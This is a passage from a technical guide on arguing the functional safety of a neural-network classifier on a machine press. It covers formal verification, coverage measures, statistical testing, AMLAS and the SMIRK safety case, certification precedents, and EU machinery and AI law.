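They divide this error into three parts. The *Bayes error* is what even the best possible classifier would get wrong, such as photographs in which glare completely hides a chip. The *approximation error* is the extra error of the best network the chosen architecture allows. The *estimation error* is how much worse the trained network is than that best network. Careful data collection, design and training should reduce the last two, ideally to zero, and each activity then adds to the prior confidence.

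This is a useful way to organise evidence, but it doesn't yet produce a number. Nobody has shown, for example, that two labellers and a W-shaped lifecycle justify 70% confidence in a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The hope that training removes all avoidable error also seems unrealistic when networks misread 42 digits in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues describe their mapping as an initial idea and list open problems, including the assumptions that tests are independent and that operating conditions stay constant. They expect dependence between successive demands to matter little when failures are rare. That may be true for errors on separate objects, but it is unlikely to be true for errors on 30 photographs of the same object.

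They also equate G with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. For the press, G has to include only dangerous errors, with each wrong object treated as a demand. G also excludes hardware failures, which the standard's target includes.

Later research in this line replaces the single error rate with many local ones. It divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the system will meet each cell and how often the network errs inside it, and adds up the products. If a cell holds 2% of future wrong objects and the network errs on 0.1% of the inputs there, the cell contributes 0.00002 to the total. This shows where the risk is concentrated, but the estimate of how often each cell occurs comes from the same photographs, so it also leaves out a plastic film that nobody photographed.

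### Proof by reachability

Tests check some inputs, whereas *formal verification* proves a statement about all inputs in a region. In one method, *reachability analysis*, engineers define a region, such as every version of a bracket photograph in which each pixel differs from the original by at most one brightness step. Software calculates the *reachable set*, which contains all the scores the network can produce for that region. If "reject" has the highest score everywhere in the set, no image in the region can make the network confirm a disc.

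Rectification makes this calculation difficult. A unit that computes max(0, x) behaves differently for negative and positive x. If x can have either sign within the region, an exact method has to split the region and follow both parts, and 20 such units may produce about a million parts. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues describe the problem as NP-complete, a class of problems for which no fast general method is known. Their method, in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), stores each part by its corners, edges and faces. A convolution then only moves the corners, and the software uses their positions to determine whether a part needs splitting. The method can also trace a wrong answer back to the pixels that cause it.

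Faster methods calculate a set of possible outputs that is slightly too large or too small. Suppose one pixel, with a brightness from 0 to 1, feeds two units that both pass its value on. The score for "reject" is the first unit's output plus 0.2, and the score for "disc" is the second unit's output, so "reject" always wins by 0.2. A method that doesn't account for both units reading the same pixel calculates a range of 0.2 to 1.2 for "reject" and 0 to 1 for "disc". Because these ranges overlap, the method can't prove that "reject" always wins.

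| Calculated set | If it contains no wrong answer | If it contains a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Proof for the whole region | The network really makes the error |
| Too large | Proof for the whole region | Possibly a false alarm |
| Too small | No proof | The network really makes the error |

Yang and colleagues applied their exact method to a network for the small CIFAR-10 images. For VGG16, a large classifier for ordinary photographs, they used a faster version that computes only part of the exact set, so it can find errors but can't rule them out.

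In 2022, the annual competition for verification tools, VNN-COMP, included tasks on VGG16, which has 138 million weights, more than twice as many as AlexNet. The tasks ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. The number of units that can switch within the region therefore matters more to what a tool can prove than the number of weights does. Larger regions let more units switch. In 2024, TR 5469 still described scaling such guarantees to large networks as a challenge.

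The small size of the regions is a bigger limitation for the press. Even if a region allows every pixel to change by one step, moving the bracket by 2 mm usually takes the photograph outside it. A proof for 10,000 photographs covers only the tiny regions around them, and it assumes that each photograph is labelled correctly. Many tools use exact arithmetic, so their proofs may not cover rounding in the installed code.

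Formal verification would be more useful for the outline check, which accepts an object only if all 720 measured distances lie between 38.9 and 40.5 mm. Proving that the code does this for every possible list of distances is routine for existing program-proving tools. The proof would not cover the step that finds the edges in the photograph.

### Coverage measures

Coverage measures are useful in ordinary software because the structure of the code partly follows that of the problem. The timer code has a branch that handles late answers because a requirement mentions them, so a test that reaches this branch also tests the requirement. TR 5469 notes that most AI technology based on data lacks this correspondence; in AlexNet, for example, no single unit handles chipped discs.

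Since the code of a network has hardly any branches, researchers have proposed measures that look at the values of its units instead.

| Measure | What the tests have to achieve | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Every unit exceeds a chosen value at least once | A few varied photographs may achieve most of it |
| Section coverage | Each unit's range in training is cut into, say, 1,000 sections, and a value falls into every one | Takes at least 1,000 photographs, but looks at each unit separately |
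| Boundary coverage | Every unit goes above and below its range in training | Unnatural images achieve it most easily |
| Sign-change coverage | One unit switches on or off by itself within its layer and thereby switches a unit in the next layer | AlexNet has 16.8 million such pairs between two of its last layers alone |

The last measure is modelled on modified condition/decision coverage and is the only one of the four that accounts for how units act together. Suppose one photograph switches on unit A and another switches on unit B. Neuron coverage of the two units is then 100%, but no test has switched both on at once, as a photograph of a rusty bracket under glare may do.

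None of these measures gives a failure probability. A test set can reach every section of every unit without containing a single bent bracket. The measures are more useful for finding gaps in the test set. If no test activates a group of units, the team can look for training photographs that do and ask why the test set has nothing similar. Coverage of the listed conditions, such as every pair of lighting and surface, is easier to defend to an assessor because each missing combination is a specific situation that the tests left out.

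### Test results as grounds for a SIL claim

The case for statistical evidence is unusually strong for classifiers. Traceability and code review reveal little about the weights, so tests are the only direct evidence of how the network behaves. The network is fixed and keeps no state between inputs, and a press can run thousands of trials a day. According to TR 5469, statistics can give a confidence interval for the error rate under a given distribution of inputs, but not a hard upper bound. This information still counts towards justifying Class II and Class III technology.

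Statistics never give certainty, and Ladkin and Littlewood argue that 95% confidence is not enough for a requirement that has to hold. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out much of functional safety, since engineers also estimate the failure rates of relays and chips from samples. Jones doubts the whole approach because he considers empirical research on software testing so scarce that hardly anybody knows how reliable software is. His argument is a good one against borrowing failure rates from other programs, but not against testing the program in question.

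The assumption about future conditions is the more serious weakness. The team can buy more objects and run more trials, but testing can't establish that fewer than one wrong object in 12,500 will be of an unfamiliar kind. The team has to support that claim by controlling the workplace, with a fixed lamp, an enclosed table, approved suppliers and a feeder that physically excludes most objects. A factory can do much of this, so statistical evidence for a SIL 1 function on the press is plausible, though such evidence would be much weaker on a public road.

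Ladkin and Littlewood see significant obstacles to relying on statistical testing alone for SIL 2 and above. They usually want knowledge of the design as well, though that is rarely enough by itself. On the press, the outline check can supply most of this knowledge, because engineers can review its code and prove it correct.

Experience in service can add to the evidence, but slowly. Zhao and colleagues suggest restricting how people use the system at first and relaxing the restrictions as confidence grows. The press, for example, could start out behind a locked guard. At three wrong objects a day, one press would take 34 years to reach 37,500. A hundred identical presses would take about four months, as long as nobody retrains the network in the meantime.

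## Assembling the safety case and having it assessed

The press team's records now include a hazard analysis, a data audit, tool checks and test reports. A *safety case* organizes such records into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety engineers often draw this argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. They break a single claim at the top into smaller claims until a record directly supports each one.

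### A safety case for the press

The top claim could be that, while the press works within its stated conditions, the ram descends on a wrong object less than once in 100,000 hours. That rate is the upper limit for SIL 1. Eight smaller claims support the top claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover every dangerous error | Hazard analysis, software requirements, independent review | A hazard is missing |
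| The photographs meet the data requirements | Gauge measurements, coverage report, label audit | Nobody listed some condition |
| Training used exactly the approved photographs | Log of photographs loaded, repeated training run | A framework bug recurs in both runs |
| The model files contain the trained network | Structure reports, bit-for-bit comparison of weights | Nobody has qualified the checking tools |
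| The installed code gives the network's answers in time | Comparison on the press's own processor, timing analysis | Rounding changes an answer on some untested photograph |
| The controller detects its own dangerous faults | Failure rates, fault injection | The injected faults differ from real ones |
| The outline check rejects wrong outlines | Proof of the limits, camera tests | The proof omits the step that finds the edges |
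| The complete function rejects wrong objects | Trials without a dangerous failure | Future objects differ from the tested ones |

Only the hardware figures and the trials produce a failure rate. The other records mostly justify applying that rate to the press on the factory floor. If the team ran its trials with 32-bit weights and then installed an 8-bit version to save memory, every report would still be correct, but the trials would have tested a different network from the one installed. Each record therefore needs the checksum of the file it concerns, so that an assessor can trace the installed program back to the photographs.

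The numbers also have to fit into one allowance. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that part of a SIL's budget for dangerous random failures has to go to the errors of the AI model. Strictly, a classifier's errors are systematic, but wrong objects arrive at random, so it makes sense to add up the rates. With one wrong object per eight-hour shift, 37,500 perfect trials would use up the whole SIL 1 allowance and leave nothing for other causes. The team could divide the allowance like this:

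| Cause | Share | Permitted per hour | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objects of a tested kind | 75% | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50,000 trials without a failure |
| Wrong objects of an untested kind | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | See below |
| Hardware faults | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | At most 500 FIT dangerous and undetected |

The second row is the part of the case easiest to challenge. If the function failed on every object of an untested kind, such objects could arrive at most once in 500,000 hours, or 57 years of continuous running, which no team could show in advance. If the outline check stopped 99% of them, they could arrive once in 5,000 hours, or about every seven months, which is believable for an enclosed table with a fixed feeder. An assessor would then ask where the 99% comes from, because the team can measure it only on objects it has thought of. A plastic lid of the right size, for example, would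 pass the outline check every time.

The team can at least find out early if this claim is wrong. Whenever the press rejects an object, somebody should record what it was. Finding five unlisted kinds of object in the first 5,000 hours would contradict the assumed arrival rate, even if the ram stayed up each time.

### Lifecycle proposals

Several groups have proposed complete lifecycles that produce this kind of evidence. *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems*, a 2020 white paper by Putzer and Wozniak from the Munich research institute fortiss, treats AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software. Its lifecycle begins at a "solution level" that includes the user and the surroundings, because most hazards arise from putting a system into an environment. It then moves down to the machine and its parts.

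For each AI part, developers choose an *AI blueprint*, a template process for one kind of AI. The example for neural networks is a V-shaped process that runs from data preparation and network design through training to verification and deployment. It starts from the requirements and a required performance level. It produces the finished network, along with an argument and an "uncertainty confidence indicator", which expresses how much the methods used can be trusted.

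An indicator like this could let an assessor compare a network with a target, but the white paper leaves its definition to later work. *AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) adds methods and metrics for each phase. The white paper also contributed to a German application rule, VDE-AR-E 2842-61.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean developed their W-shaped process between July 2019 and March 2020. Cima and colleagues describe its steps:

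1. Set the requirements for the system and for the learned part.
2. Collect, label and process the data.
3. Fix the metrics, candidate networks and training environment before training starts.
4. Train and compare networks until one is best.
5. Evaluate that one network on the test data and pass its failure cases to the safety assessment.
6. Convert it for the target hardware.
7. Verify the converted network's running time, memory use and accuracy.
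8. Verify independently that the developers used the data correctly throughout.
9. Verify the system against its requirements.

The eighth step is easy to leave out. On the press, it could reveal that the training software had skipped the night camera's photographs.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the safety case itself. Its method, from the University of York, has six stages: scope, safety requirements for the learned part, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with its own argument, based on a pattern supplied by the method. Together the stages produce 34 items of evidence, including documents and data sets. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. A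 press team would therefore have to add separate arguments for hardware faults and tools.

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU research project led by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, adds procedures for data, training and inference to the functional safety management that IEC 61508 requires of companies.

| Proposal | Main output | Tried on |
|---|---|---|
| fortiss | Network with an argument and a confidence indicator | No trial in the white paper |
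| EASA and Daedalean | Trained network whose performance guarantees survive conversion | Visual landing guidance, detection of other aircraft, further aviation uses |
| York (AMLAS) | 34 items of evidence and an argument for each stage | Simulated pedestrian braking, among others |
| SAFEXPLAIN | Extended safety management procedures | Demonstrators from cars, railways and space |
| ZHAW | Five model files with checks between them | Traffic signs and simple shapes |

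The first three of these proposals appeared well before 2024, when Doran and Veljanovska wrote that they knew of no publications on workflows for safe and dependable deep networks. Work on neural networks in general goes back further. Putzer and Wozniak cite a 1996 proposal to certify the training process, a waterfall-style process from 1999, and a safety lifecycle that Kurd, Kelly and Austin published in 2006. That lifecycle is for hybrid networks, in which engineers insert knowledge they understand before training and extract a refined version afterwards. This has something in common with ZHAW's fixed edge filter. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) also proposed five safety concepts and a development process meant to bring learned components into line with functional safety standards.

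ZHAW's workflow also aims for an unbroken trail from design to deployment, and it checks the trained file for the same reason that the W covers conversion. But it is much narrower, since it begins with a network design and doesn't cover how to derive data requirements from hazards or how many tests a claim needs. It is also more concrete, providing particular files, small tools that compare them, and a split between dependable and ordinary execution. A press team could therefore combine the proposals by building its argument with AMLAS and using ZHAW's comparison reports as evidence in the learning and deployment stages.

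### The SMIRK safety case

The most detailed public example comes from SMILE, a series of Swedish projects. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports on workshops held in the first project, where car industry experts confirmed that the car safety standard ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep networks. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pedestrian emergency brake built in the third project, whose code, data and complete AMLAS safety case for the learned part are public.

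SMIRK runs only in a simulator, under deliberately easy conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a speed of at most 70 km/h, no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a network called YOLOv5s processes the camera image and draws a box around any pedestrian it detects. A second network, an *autoencoder*, compresses and reconstructs the part of the image inside the box. A poor reconstruction suggests the object is unlike the training data, and SMIRK does not brake for it. Finally, a few fixed rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.

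The press can always stay safe by keeping its ram up, but SMIRK has no equivalent safe action. If it misses a pedestrian, the car may hit them, although the driver can still brake. If it brakes hard for nothing, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, the driver can't counteract it. A check that rejects doubtful detections therefore makes ghost braking less likely but missed pedestrians more likely.

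#### Data and results

The simulator produced 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes, about 185 GB in total. The pedestrian scenes used only eight figures, so the team split the data by figure. They trained the networks on a man in casual clothes, a man in a business suit and a woman in business casual. The final test used a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a different company ran that test.

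A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the drawn box and the true box is at least half the area they cover together. These are the results on the final test data:

| Measure | Limit | YOLOv5s alone | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
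| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The autoencoder was necessary to meet the limit for false detections, and it rejected every simple shape. But it also increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 m almost 18-fold. In the published breakdown, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker. Nobody in the training data wears work clothes, so the autoencoder probably rejected him as unlike that data. SMIRK also never rechecks an object after rejecting it. Borg and colleagues single out distant children as the difficult group, but on a country road a worker close to the car matters at least as much.

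The results in the last row also use a looser limit than the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences must have no more than one miss, so up to 1% may fail, but the results allow 3%. With the autoencoder, SMIRK meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. An independent assessor should catch this kind of mismatch, which can be found here only because the team published both documents.

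To test the complete system, the team chose 25 of 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, enough to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m away, and the car had barely slowed from 16 m/s when it hit them. In the other, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before impact. Both count as passes because the requirement is to start braking, not to avoid the collision. SMIRK showed no ghost braking in the 13 scenarios with simple shapes, and it also passed when the scenarios' values were slightly altered.

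These tests are far too few to establish a failure rate. Even if 25 randomly chosen scenarios all ran without a failure, they would only support an upper limit of 11% on the failure rate. The 93% threshold comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from an acceptable accident rate, so the case doesn't establish a safety integrity level.

SMIRK's safety case is more convincing as a demonstration of the work involved. Reviewers inspected the requirements and the data specification separately before they met, and the team used the overlap between their findings to estimate how many faults they had missed. If one reviewer finds ten faults, another finds eight and four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8/4 = 20. Together they have found 14, so an estimated six remain. A press team could use the same method to check its hazard list.

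The case was peer reviewed for a journal but did not go through certification. A real assessment requires someone to sign, but the companies involved were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability. As a result, the published record largely omits who contributed what.

### What a change reopens

A safety case describes one version of a system. When something changes, the team uses the links between claims and records to decide what to repeat.

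| Change on the press | Reopens | Can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with new photographs | Data audit, training log, model files, code comparison, activation limits, trials | Hardware failure rates, proof of the outline check |
| New camera | Operating conditions, photographs, outline limits, trials, and probably training | Records for the file-checking tools |
| New framework version, same weights | The tool record for the next training run | Everything about the installed press |
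| New C compiler | Code comparison, timing, memory use, checks on the final program | Data, training and model files |
| New steel supplier | Hazard list, data coverage, trials with the new parts | Tools, code and hardware |

A framework update does not immediately affect the press. The team can test the new version by repeating the old training run. If the weights match bit for bit, the later records still apply. If they differ, installing the new weights counts as retraining, even though the photographs are the same.

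The outline check's code and the proof of its limits remain valid after retraining, but the retrained network may confirm different wrong objects, including more that the check also accepts. The team therefore has to test the network and the check together again.

If the team kept the photographs from its 50,000 trials, it may not have to repeat the physical trials when it changes the program. Running the photographs through the new program takes about an hour and a half at ten images a second, compared with 17 days for the physical trials. As with any reused test set, each release then has to pass at a stricter confidence level. For ten releases this is 99.5%, which takes about 88,000 objects instead of 50,000. The team is allowed to learn only whether a release passed, and it needs new objects after a failure. The stored photographs can't be used this way if the camera changes, so changing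 the camera usually takes more work than retraining.

### What assessors have accepted

"Certified" can refer to a company's process, a component near the network, or a complete safety function. The French metrology laboratory LNE, for example, certifies machine-learning processes under a scheme that *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* describes as a quality assurance standard. Such a certificate can support the claim that a team works carefully, but it gives no error rate for a particular network.

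In May 2026, the chip design company Synopsys announced what it called the first product certification under ISO/PAS 8800, the car specification. *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026) reports that SGS TÜV Saar carried out the evaluation. The product is a circuit block for MACsec, a technology that protects Ethernet communication inside a vehicle. It keeps data between sensors and processors unaltered and on time, as a neural network using those data needs them to be. The block itself doesn't recognise anything, so the certificate is no precedent for a trained classifier. ISO/PAS 8800 also does not assign SILs.

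The testing company TÜV SÜD has announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose software tests AI systems without needing access to their weights or training data and gives statistical results with confidence limits. TÜV SÜD is an official assessment body for machinery and says manufacturers can use QuantPi's results in its assessments. It also says few established procedures currently produce test evidence suitable for this purpose.

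The partnership is more relevant to the press than the Synopsys certificate is, because it concerns the behaviour of a trained model. But it is only an agreement about a test method and doesn't approve any classifier. A tester who never sees the training data also can't tell whether the test objects appeared in it, so the manufacturer has to show separately that they did not.

None of these examples shows that an assessor has accepted a trained classifier in a safety function with a stated SIL. To show that, a certificate would have to name the complete function, the standard and its edition, the SIL, the operating conditions and the exact version of the weights. It would also have to specify how much of the risk reduction depends on the network. If a light curtain or an outline check provides all of the risk reduction, the certificate provides little evidence about the classifier.

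### EU law

A press sold in the European Union will also have to comply with the new Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The regulation requires an independent assessment body, called a notified body, to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves fully or partly by itself through machine learning. This requirement also covers such systems when they are built into a machine.

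It is debatable whether this includes the press's network, which learned during development but can't change in service. "Self-evolving" is a better description of a system that keeps learning than of one with fixed weights. The team should settle the question with a notified body before planning the assessment, because the answer affects both cost and timing.

For control systems with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation also requires the machine to record data about its safety-related decisions, and this data must remain available for a year. A log of the safety software versions installed after delivery must remain available for five years. Both requirements fit the press's safety case, which already needs a record of rejected objects and a checksum for every release. A factory can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it retrains the network in a way the manufacturer did not plan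 and this creates a new hazard or increases a risk so that further protective measures are necessary.

The AI Act has its own category of high-risk AI, which includes safety components of products that other EU laws require to be independently assessed. Developers of high-risk systems need risk management, suitable and representative data, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no error rate and does not use SILs, so complying with it would not replace the calculation for the press.

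These duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. An amending law, the digital omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The press team should check the amended text to see how far the duties apply directly to machinery, since the Machinery Regulation covers the same function. A press sold in February 2027 has to comply with the Machinery Regulation, but the AI Act's high-risk duties will not yet apply to it.
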